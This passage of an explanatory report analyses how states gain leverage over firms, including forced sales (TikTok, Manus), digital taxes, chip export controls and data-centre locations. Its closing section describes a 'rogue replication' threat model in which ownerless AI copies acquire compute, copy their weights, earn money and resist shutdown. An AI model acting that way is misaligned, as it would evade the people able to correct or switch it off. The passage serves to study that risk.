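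In April 2025 a deal was close but stalled when China withheld approval after Trump announced new tariffs. The US and Chinese governments agreed on a framework in Madrid that September and a trade truce the following month. When the deal closed, Trump thanked President Xi Jinping for approving it, writing, "He could have gone the other way, but didn't". Licensing the algorithm helped because ByteDance could say it had not sold the algorithm, and the US government could say Americans were running it.

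China could veto the export of ByteDance's algorithm, which would have denied the United States a working TikTok under American owners, but it could not stop the United States from removing TikTok from the US market.

### Manus

China went further with Manus by reversing a sale that had already closed. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding on its own. According to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), Manus's developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan.

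In May 2025 Manus raised USD 75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and reincorporated in Singapore, which got it around US limits on investment in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) notes that founders and investors had hoped such moves, nicknamed "Singapore-washing", would free them from both the US and Chinese governments.

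Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than USD 2 billion. Chinese regulators began examining the deal in January, including whether it broke technology export rules. In March they barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel the purchase.

On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent of Meta again, saying that it had to comply with rules "in specific parts of the world", as ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports. It planned to delete the data that certain users had generated since 29 December and gave them until 23 August to save it. A person briefed on China's order had expected otherwise, telling the Financial Times that it was mostly a warning to others because a completed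 deal is hard to reverse, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The state-owned China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the split a rare unwinding of a major cross-border technology deal.

Manus's registration in Singapore did not protect it from Chinese pressure. China could put pressure on its founders, much as France could on Pavel Durov, and could also threaten Meta's advertising sales to Chinese firms. Outsiders can't tell which kind of pressure mattered more.

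Cancelling the sale could not undo all its effects. Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products, and its engineers had had months to learn how the agent worked. The cancellation also did not move Manus's business back to China. The order may have a larger effect on other Chinese founders, who now know that moving to Singapore may not be enough to let them sell to an American company.

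### India's ban without a sale

In June 2020, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on security grounds, without asking ByteDance to sell TikTok. Two weeks earlier, 20 Indian soldiers had died in a border clash with China. TikTok had about 200 million users in India, more than in any other foreign market. The press reported talks with the Indian conglomerate Reliance that summer, but no deal followed. India made the ban permanent in January 2021, and ByteDance then cut most of its roughly 2,000 jobs there.

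In its order, India did not promise to allow the app if ByteDance sold it, so a buyer might have paid for an app that stayed illegal. ByteDance also earned little in India at the time, which made the loss easier to bear. Instagram and YouTube soon launched their own short-video features in India, and much of the audience moved to these American services.

If India wanted to keep Indians' data away from a Chinese company and punish China, the ban at least partly worked. But India got no shares in TikTok and no say over its algorithm, and it gave up the chance to use its market as leverage over ByteDance later.

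### What the threat can obtain

A state can most easily obtain what is already in its territory. It can demand local owners, local data storage and local control over moderation, and check whether the firm has complied. Grindr's new owners got a whole business because all its important parts could stay in the United States.

Technology developed abroad is harder to obtain through a forced sale. An owner facing a ban may prefer to lose the market rather than sell its technology to a competitor, and its home state may forbid the transfer even if the owner would accept the price. After a sale, the former owner still knows how the product works. If the buyer still needs the former owner's engineers, it is less independent than its share of the company suggests.

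Threatening a ban is also more useful to the state than imposing one. A ban removes the foreign owner's reason to bargain and takes the product away from the state's own citizens. Because 170 million Americans used TikTok, the US government had its own reasons to avoid a ban, which gave ByteDance some bargaining power.

A partial sale preserves some of the state's leverage. ByteDance still has a stake, a licence fee and an advertising business to lose in the United States, so a later president could threaten it again. It would have had less reason to comply if it had sold everything.

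## Does being anchored make firms obey?

A firm that would lose too much by leaving a country usually obeys the rules there, but it also has a strong reason to try to change them. It may work through the host state's politics, or ask its home state to put pressure on the host.

### Why a host state gains power once the plant is built

The classic argument that a tied firm will give way comes from the economist Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A country that wants a foreign company to open a copper mine has to offer good terms, because the company can still invest elsewhere. Once the mine is open, the company can't move it, so the government can demand a larger share. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as turning into hostages.

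*Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015) explains the shift with a bargaining model. Suppose a mine costs the company 40 to build and then earns 100. Before construction, neither side gets anything without a deal, so two equally strong negotiators split the gain of 60. The company recovers its 40, and each side gains 30.

After construction, the state can reopen the talks. If they fail, the company gets nothing and the state keeps a mine worth 40 to it. The two sides now split only the other 60 equally, so the state gets 70 and the company gets 30, less than it spent. If the state couldn't run the mine alone, each side would get 50, and the company would make a profit of 10.

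A company that expects to lose money this way won't build the mine. Governments therefore sign stability agreements, which typically promise not to change the terms for 20 to 60 years, but they don't always keep them. Mongolia passed a mining law in 1997 that offered such agreements, and in 2006, as metal prices rose, it introduced a windfall tax of 68 per cent on copper and gold. But it wanted foreign investors to build a large new mine at Oyu Tolgoi, and they would not commit while the tax was in force. Parliament voted to abolish the tax in 2009, shortly before the investors signed.

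Vernon's argument fits mines and oil fields best. In 1987, the political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested it on manufacturing in developing countries and did not find the same built-in tendency for firms to lose power over time. A factory that depends on new designs from its parent company is worth much less to a government that seizes it.

### When a large market's rules spread

Customers also tie firms to large markets, and a large market's rules can change what a firm sells elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the seat of the European Union's institutions. The EU regulates only what firms do in its own market, but a firm may find it cheaper to make one product that meets EU rules than to make a separate version for other markets.

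Suppose a phone maker sells 100 million phones a year outside the EU, and an EU rule adds USD 1 to the cost of each phone. Following the rule worldwide costs an extra USD 100 million a year. If a separate production line for the EU costs USD 150 million, the firm will follow the rule everywhere. If it can make the EU version with a software setting for USD 5 million, it will follow the rule only in the EU.

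Apple has applied one EU rule worldwide but limited another mostly to the EU. The EU required new phones to have a USB-C charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple began putting one on new iPhones worldwide in 2023. When the EU made Apple allow rival app stores, Apple kept them off iPhones in most other countries.

Bradford's account includes this limit. She also argues that the regulator needs the expertise and the will to enforce strict rules, and that the rules must target something that can't easily move, such as consumers. Her theory explains how far a rule spreads once it exists, but firms can still try to weaken a rule before it is adopted or have it repealed later.

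### Exit, voice and the need for investment

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so they no longer pressed the railway to improve.

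An anchored firm can't leave, so it has more reason to complain. Suppose a new rule would cost a firm 200, and lobbying would raise the chance of defeating the rule by 20 percentage points. A firm that has to stay should be willing to spend up to 40 on lobbying. A firm that could leave at a cost of 50 should spend at most 10, because it would leave rather than pay 200, which limits its loss to 50.

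But Hirschman also thought that people listen more to a complaint if the person making it might leave. An anchored firm therefore has more reason to lobby, but its threats to leave are less credible.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave a reason why governments might listen to firms anyway. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he pointed out that a government can forbid a firm to do something but can't easily order it to invest. If firms invest less, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Officials know this, so even without being asked, they may drop a policy that business would dislike. Firms have this influence even if they can't leave, because they can keep their old factories and still decide not to build new ones.

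Ireland's dispute with the European Commission over Apple is what Lindblom's argument would predict. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to EUR 13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland went to court to avoid receiving the money, saying it wanted to give businesses certainty about tax, and lost in 2024.

David Vogel, another political scientist, objected that the power of American business has risen and fallen. Business lost many fights over pollution and consumer safety in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the economy needed private investment as much as ever. This is a good objection to any claim that business always wins. Lindblom's argument is also about business as a whole, so by his reasoning a single foreign firm that employs few people in the country has less power.

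### Canada's digital services tax

Canada tried to tax companies that wanted to keep their Canadian customers. The Government of Canada's *Digital Services Tax Act* (2024), which became law on 20 June 2024, imposed a 3 per cent tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, including from online advertising, marketplaces and social media. The tax applied to revenue earned since January 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Finance announced repeal of digital services tax*. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025.

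The companies stayed in Canada, and some paid the digital services tax early. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Set to Complete Refunds of Defunct Digital Services Tax* (2026), Canada had collected about CAD 647 million before it dropped the tax. Google passed on some of the cost by adding a 2.5 per cent fee to advertisements shown in Canada.

They also fought the tax. *Who wanted to kill the Digital Services Tax?* (Penrose, 2025) reports that technology companies and the US Chamber of Commerce had lobbied against it for years. On 3 June 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a US technology lobby, published a letter to members of President Trump's cabinet. In it, CCIA and five other trade groups asked the US government to pursue all options to make Canada and Britain drop their digital taxes (CCIA, 2025). On 27 June CCIA asked for an investigation under section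 301 of US trade law, which can lead to tariffs. Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax the same day.

Canada gave in two days later. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations with* (2025) announced on 29 June that the government would halt the next day's collection and introduce a law to repeal the tax. In return, the two countries would resume talks and aim for a deal by 21 July. The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) repealed the tax in March 2026. It backdated the repeal to the day the tax became law and required the government to refund companies' payments with interest.

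The two countries missed the July deadline and still had no deal over a year later. AFP's *US, Canada fail to reach trade pact to avert Trump tariffs* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney promised to match new US tariffs "dollar for dollar". In September he told Parliament he would not bring back the digital tax. *Carney says he won't backtrack on digital services tax, streamers' CanCon payments* (Karadeglija, 2026) notes that he had ended the talks partly because the United States still objected to Canada's Online Streaming Act, even though his government had said in June that it would drop the payments the act required from streaming services. Canada's concessions had therefore not ended the American demands.

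The companies got what they wanted, but it is less clear that they caused it. Their own lobbying in Canada had failed for years, and the government gave way only when Trump put the trade talks at risk. The US government also had its own objection to foreign taxes on American companies. Western Standard's *Petition calls on Carney government to restore $3.7 billion Google tax* (2026) quotes the line "Only America should be allowed to tax American firms" from a 2025 White House fact sheet.

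Hirschman's argument fits the companies well. They kept their Canadian business and used voice in Ottawa and Washington. Lindblom's argument fits Canada's government less well, because businesses openly asked it to give way. Powell River Peak's *Calls mount for pause on Canada's digital services tax targeting tech giants* reports that Canadian business groups also wanted a pause, since they feared US retaliation against Canadian pension funds and investments.

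### The minimum tax and US groups

They feared retaliation under section 899, a proposal in Trump's budget bill. It would have raised US taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair to American firms. The Canadian groups warned that it could affect any American asset owned by a Canadian and the US operations of Canadian companies. The United States would have been using other countries' investments there to put pressure on their governments.

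One of its targets was a rule in the OECD's global minimum tax. Under that rule, if the country where a group books its profit doesn't collect the top-up tax, other countries where the group operates can. Those countries could therefore tax American groups even though the United States had not adopted the minimum tax.

On 28 June 2025, the day before Canada gave in, the G7 (2025) accepted in a statement that groups with a US parent should be fully exempt from these collection rules. The G7 called the removal of section 899 "crucial to this overall understanding". On 5 January 2026, the wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions that negotiates the rules approved a version of this plan, set out in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026).

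| Who can tax a US group's lightly taxed foreign profit | Original rules | If the group chooses the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| The country where the group books the profit, through its own minimum tax | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign country where a holding company owns the affiliate | Yes | No |
| Other foreign countries where the group operates | Yes | No |
| The United States, under its own minimum taxes | Yes | Yes |

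Groups from any country whose tax system qualifies can use the exemption, but Eversheds Sutherland's *What a relief* notes that at first only the US system qualified. The exemption applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, warns US groups that the full rules still cover 2024 and 2025.

The exemption can save a group money because the OECD's test applies to each country separately, while the US tax on foreign income lets a company average its foreign taxes across countries. Suppose the shoe company has a US parent and books 30 of profit on the island, which has no minimum tax. It also earns 30 in Germany and pays 25 per cent, or 7.5, in tax there. Under the OECD's rules, it owes 4.5 on the island profit. Under the US tax, it owes 12.6 per cent of the combined 60, or 7.56, minus a credit for 90 per cent of the German tax, which leaves about 0.8.

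The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* claims that US companies now owe only US minimum taxes. This is an overstatement, since any country can still charge its own minimum tax on the profits they book there. But the island now has less reason to do so. Under the original rules, it gained little by not collecting the 4.5, because other countries could collect it instead. Now it can attract US groups by not collecting it. The OECD plans to check by 2029 whether profits are moving to low-tax places that don't charge their own minimum tax.

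The threat to revive section 899 probably helped secure the agreement. Accounting Today's *OECD finalizes agreement on global minimum tax* reports that Republicans in Congress had threatened to revive the section, and that exempting US companies effectively ended the threat.

An exemption freed American companies from some foreign taxes but made them more dependent on their home government. A group needs a US parent to use the exemption, so a company that moves its parent abroad could lose it. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows the risk of relying on a home government that can turn against the firm.

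### Which states have leverage?

Canada's market was large enough to make the companies pay the tax but too small to protect the tax from American pressure. The United States bought about three quarters of Canada's goods exports in 2024, while Canada bought about a sixth of America's. New American tariffs would mainly hurt Canadian exporters, such as carmakers and metal producers, rather than the technology companies that owed the tax.

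The EU has a much larger market than Canada, but it also accepted the exemption for US groups, probably in part because its companies have large investments in the United States. Yet American pressure doesn't always work. Britain kept its 2 per cent digital services tax in the trade deal it announced with the United States in May 2025.

A small state has little leverage if it can withhold only access to its customers, unless it acts with other states. It has more if it controls something that firms can't get elsewhere, as Mongolia does with its copper. But a small state may also depend heavily on a few firms. In recent years, ten corporate groups have paid more than half of Ireland's corporation tax, so losing even one would leave the budget short.

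### When dependence gives a state control

To control a firm, a state must first be able to do without it, or at least bear the loss longer than the firm can. In the mining example, the state's share rose to 70 only because the state could run the mine by itself. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal expect a country to need foreign companies less as it develops, because it will have better infrastructure and more skilled workers.

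The state also has to see what the firm is doing. In the model, voters can tax only the mining income they can see. If 60 of that income stays in the country and the tax rate is 20 per cent, they collect 12 if they see all of it and 6 if they see half. A regulator faces the same problem if an exchange like Binance hides where its customers are.

Finally, firms must not have captured the state. A state is captured when its officials serve the firms they are supposed to control. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal argue that a mining company has reason to support friendly politicians, pay bribes or ask its home government to make aid depend on good terms for the company, but they have only anecdotal evidence that companies do this. Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2023), in *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining*, argue that research on bargaining between multinationals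 and states has neglected differences in host countries' politics. Those differences matter here because two states may have the same power over a firm but only one may be willing to use it.

Canada seems to have met all three conditions if we look only at the technology companies. They were not threatening to leave, Canada could see enough of their revenue to tax it, and its government had kept the tax through years of lobbying. It still gave in, because the companies' home state could hurt the rest of its economy. A state therefore has to be able to withstand both the loss of a firm and what the firm's allies can do to it.

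## How strongly do chips, power and customers tie AI companies to particular states?

The United States has the strongest hold over AI companies. Its government can block sales of the best chips, most of the data centres that use those chips are on its territory, and American customers provide most of the revenue of at least one leading developer. Developers need chips and data centres both to train AI models and to run them for customers. They can copy a finished model to another continent within hours, but they need chips there to run it.

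### Where the compute is

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, uses customs records and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the computing power supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. The US share has been rising. It was 60 to 63 per cent in 2022–2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures cited in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter.

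Pilz and colleagues had reached a similar result in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by listing individual systems, though their list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. A third study, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, counted places rather than computing power. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it found 132 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres) with AI chips among nine large cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet.

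| Study | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Performance of known AI supercomputers | about 75% | about 15% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 to mid-2026 | Computing power of new AI chips | 72% | about 10% |
| Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu | Cloud regions with AI chips | 20% (26 of 132) | 17% (22 of 132) |

The last row looks so different because it counts each region once, whether the region has a thousand chips or a million. The European Union had 27 of these regions and the United States had 26, but Pilz and colleagues found that the European Union had only a seventeenth as much computing power.

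The regions were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had the hardware to train models. Brazil was the only country in South America with this hardware, and South Africa the only one in Africa. A developer that left the United States could therefore run a small service in many countries, but could train a leading model in only a few.

China's share is the least certain figure because customs records don't accurately report smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute). The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute. At the top of the range, China would have about 50% more compute than under the middle estimate, but still far less than the United States.

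### Who can withhold the chips

Almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That manufacturer, TSMC, makes chips that other companies design. Anthropic trains Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*. This protects Anthropic if one designer raises its prices, but not if a war or blockade stops production in Taiwan, since all four designers rely on TSMC. Anthropic lists tension between Taiwan and China among the risks to investors.

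TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore each stop the supply of new chips. The United States can too, because its export rules cover chips made abroad with American technology. It has used this power far more than the others, and under American pressure the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

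China is trying to build its own supply of AI chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American site. A developer that lost access to American-designed chips could not replace most of them at any price.

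Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that few developers own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five are American, so the US government can often influence a developer by giving orders to the company whose chips it uses.

### Renting chips in another country

US export controls keep Chinese developers from freely buying Nvidia's best chips, so they rent them abroad, mostly in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. Their engineers stay in China and use the chips over the internet. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad provide a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models.

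Training a model in Malaysia resembles the shoe company's brand licence, because the work appears in another country while the staff stay at home. Unlike a trademark on an island, which needs no equipment, the training run needs thousands of chips that somebody had to ship to Malaysia.

The US Commerce Department used this weakness on 16 November 2026. Under its new rule, suppliers need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule covers any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting through a Singaporean affiliate. Existing providers have 90 days to get licences, and those that won't identify their customers risk losing future shipments. Oracle had already cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials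 objected.

ChinaTalk calculates that for every 10% of rented compute the rule stops, China's most advanced compute would be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay it by about five or six months. But the rule exempts chips used only to recommend products or videos, and officials will struggle to check what a chip in Johor is used for. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so for now a Chinese company can rent compute in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this, but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly.

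The location of a data centre can matter less than who supplies it. Malaysia, for example, has the buildings and provides the electricity, but the United States decides whether new chips arrive.

### How hard is it to move a data centre?

In September 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracked, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. By November, it ranked second in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), behind a site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

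| Largest sites, November 2026 | Power capacity for computing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW |
| OpenAI, Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW |

The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on satellite pictures of cooling equipment. It expects about one estimate in five to be off by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Its wider database covers only 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. Still, the five largest sites it expects by 2028 are all in the United States.

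An AI data centre takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to Epoch figures reported in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Getting a grid connection can take longer. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the utility that serves northern Virginia, said the largest new data centres there might wait up to seven years. The two figures are compatible because a company can apply for power years before it starts building, or choose a site where power is already available.

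Some developers avoid part of the wait by generating their own electricity. xAI, now part of SpaceX, used gas turbines to get its first Colossus supercomputer running in Memphis within months in 2024. But turbines need a gas supply and permits, and manufacturers have long waiting lists for large ones.

Suppose a data centre cost USD 40 billion, of which 28 billion went on chips and other equipment that the owner could ship if it moved, and 12 billion on buildings and power lines that it would have to leave behind. The site earns USD 10 billion a year after running costs. If a replacement takes two years to build and the owner can't rent capacity in the meantime, moving costs it 20 billion in lost earnings, more than the 12 billion it loses on the buildings and power lines.

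The owner could avoid most of the delay by building the new site before closing the old one, but it would then have to buy a second set of chips and might need a US export licence for them. It would also need a larger site to keep up with the biggest ones. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, the record would quadruple while a company spent 20 months replacing a record-sized site.

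A developer that rents computing power can relocate without moving any buildings, but its contracts can hold it in place. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic had USD 54.6 billion of non-cancellable computing commitments at the end of 2025. By early 2026 its long-term commitments exceeded USD 417 billion. These contracts bind it to companies rather than to a state, but its main suppliers, Amazon and Google, are American.

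The US lead in compute could shrink. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls it fragile because grids are short of capacity, permits are hard to get and local opposition is growing, though it also finds that US projects move faster than those in most other countries. These problems are more likely to send the next data centre abroad than to drive out an existing one, much as taxes affect new factories more than old ones.

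### Where the revenue comes from

Anthropic made nearly two thirds of its 2025 sales in the United States, according to Reuters. That makes it a home-regional company under the rules Rugman and Verbeke used in 2004, even before counting sales in Canada and Mexico.

Anthropic's users are much more widely spread. In September 2025 the company said that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States (Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025)). The two figures are consistent because consumers bring in little of the money. Subscriptions of all kinds brought in USD 789 million, about 17 per cent of the USD 4.6 billion Anthropic earned in 2025. Most of the rest came from customers who pay by use, such as software companies that build Claude into their products. A state with millions of users may therefore have less power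 over an AI company than that number suggests.

Comparable figures for other developers are harder to find. Alphabet and Microsoft each earned about half of their 2024 revenue in the United States, but those totals include search advertising and office software, so they are a poor guide to where AI revenue comes from. Not every developer depends on its home market. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, disclosed before its January 2026 listing in Hong Kong that it earned more than 70 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China.

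AI companies also refuse some customers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China or Russia. In 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by entities in countries it doesn't serve, which covers the foreign affiliates of Chinese multinationals. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. China would have required both companies to register their public AI services and control what those services produce, but they stayed out without negotiating terms. Anthropic gave national security as its reason, and it has kept the policy throughout its lawsuits against the US government.

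Even in the United States, Anthropic often reaches its customers through other companies. It made 47 per cent of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, which collect customers' payments and keep about 16 cents of each dollar. If a government ordered them to stop selling Claude, Anthropic would have to rebuild its relationships with many customers.

### How AI products have met European terms

Italy was the first Western country to force ChatGPT offline. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying the company had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then published more information about its use of data, gave Europeans a form to object to that use, and asked Italians to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

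OpenAI had little direct revenue to protect in Italy. When the authority fined it EUR 15 million in December 2024, the company appealed and said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue during the relevant period. But the authority was enforcing an EU-wide law, and regulators in other member states had begun asking similar questions. Under the rule for staying or leaving, the fear that other states will make the same demand is a reason to refuse, but here it was a reason to comply, because the other states already had the same law and OpenAI could meet much of it with one set of changes.

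Other developers have delayed or held back products. Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's regulator asked for more information about privacy. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing models from people and companies based in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A developer loses less by launching late than by withdrawing a product that people already use, so it can more easily make a regulator wait before launch.

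Meta went further in July 2025 by refusing to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, for example by documenting their models and respecting copyright. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

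Meta refused to sign but stayed in the European market. Although signing is voluntary, Meta must still show that it complies with the Act, and it must do so without an agreed method. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, order a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The maximum fine for Meta would be about USD 4.9 billion, based on its 2024 revenue. The Commission's use of these powers will be a better test of Meta's dependence on Europe than Meta's refusal to sign was.

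Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use its leverage over AI providers only once, because they will then reduce their dependence on that country. This argument is more convincing for energy or minerals, which a company can buy elsewhere, than for customers. Apple kept selling in the EU through years of disputes there, and AI companies have so far done the same.

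### Do data centres in the Gulf loosen the tie?

The Gulf states offer AI companies a great deal of capital. They also offer plentiful energy and land with few local objections, which the United States increasingly lacks. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5,000 MW. The Emirati company G42 is building its first large part, the 1,000 MW Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed AI company, Humain, with similar ambitions.

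Once complete, the Abu Dhabi campus would be more than twice as large as any site that Epoch expects in the United States by 2028. It would give American developers somewhere to expand if the US grid could not meet their demand, and it would give the Emirates some leverage over those developers.

But the United States attached conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which would fill only a small part of a 1,000 MW site. The Emirates also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. G42 had already agreed to stop using Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested USD 1.5 billion in it in 2024.

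American ownership extends the tie well beyond the Gulf. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. Washington can give these operators orders about chips that have already left the country, which export controls alone can't do. Under a 2018 law, US authorities can also demand data that an American company holds abroad. The researchers call their figure an initial estimate because they worked from public information and used investment as a stand-in for computing power.

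US export rules now favour companies with headquarters in the United States. A November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts shipments to these companies if the exporter reports them each month.

American suppliers also sell "sovereign" AI services, which are meant to give a government more control over data and equipment on its territory. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI increase local control, but often shift a country's dependence rather than remove it. For example, a government may gain control over who sees its hospital records but still depend on Nvidia for new chips.

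Vernon's obsolescing bargain suggests that the Emirates will gain power once the data centres are running, since the owners can't take them away. The Emirates could then raise electricity prices or demand a share of the capacity. But a data centre ages faster than a copper mine. If its chips need replacing after about five years, a host that seized the building would need American approval to replace them. Until then, the host could still do real damage by controlling working chips that American developers were counting on.

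War is another risk. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the construction of AI data centres worldwide, but could slow expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. For now, Gulf data centres make AI companies less dependent on the American grid, but do less to reduce their dependence on the American government.

### Open-weight models

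Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer's home state has almost no control over these copies. It can stop the company from publishing the next version, but it can't recall files that thousands of people have already downloaded.

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, how it used Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The order covered DeepSeek's own service but not the weights of its R1 model, which Microsoft and Amazon began offering through their cloud services that week. Despite the order, a European company could use R1 without sending anything to China.

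Even the Chinese government's influence on R1's answers was partly reversible. The model avoided subjects that China censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Within a month, the American company Perplexity published a copy it had retrained to answer questions about them.

A developer can license its weights on terms that restrict who may use them, as Meta did when it excluded Europeans from its image models. Such a licence probably deters large companies, because they have lawyers and something to lose, but it does little to stop an individual who downloads a copy from someone else.

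The US government has recognised this limit. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the most advanced models' weights, but exempted weights that anyone could already download. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it.

Every copy still needs chips and electricity. A small model runs on a laptop, which no government can easily find. Serving a large one to millions of people takes a data centre, and ChinaTalk expects the November 2026 rule to cover such services as well as training. An open-weight model therefore has little connection to its maker's state once it is published, but a company that runs it at that scale depends on the states that supply its chips and power.

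## Would AI systems running without an owner be held by the same ties?

An AI system without an owner would have few of the ties that hold a multinational in place, but it would constantly need chips and electricity, and whoever controls those could switch it off. The more copies were running, the more easily a state could find the chips. Ten thousand copies of a good model might fit on one rack, while a million could need more power than the largest AI data centre in the world.

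An AI system runs without an owner when no person or company directs it or answers for it. Researchers study this scenario, but no such system is known to exist so far.

### How the scenario runs

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, set out this scenario and called it rogue replication. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) draws on METR's account to describe systems that acquire computing resources, copy their weights to new servers and adapt when someone tries to shut them down. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

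*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which also relies on METR, includes earning money among the necessary abilities, because the copies have to pay for their computers. It predicts a kind of natural selection in which copies that earn more or avoid detection better would spread at the expense of the rest, even if nobody had designed them to.
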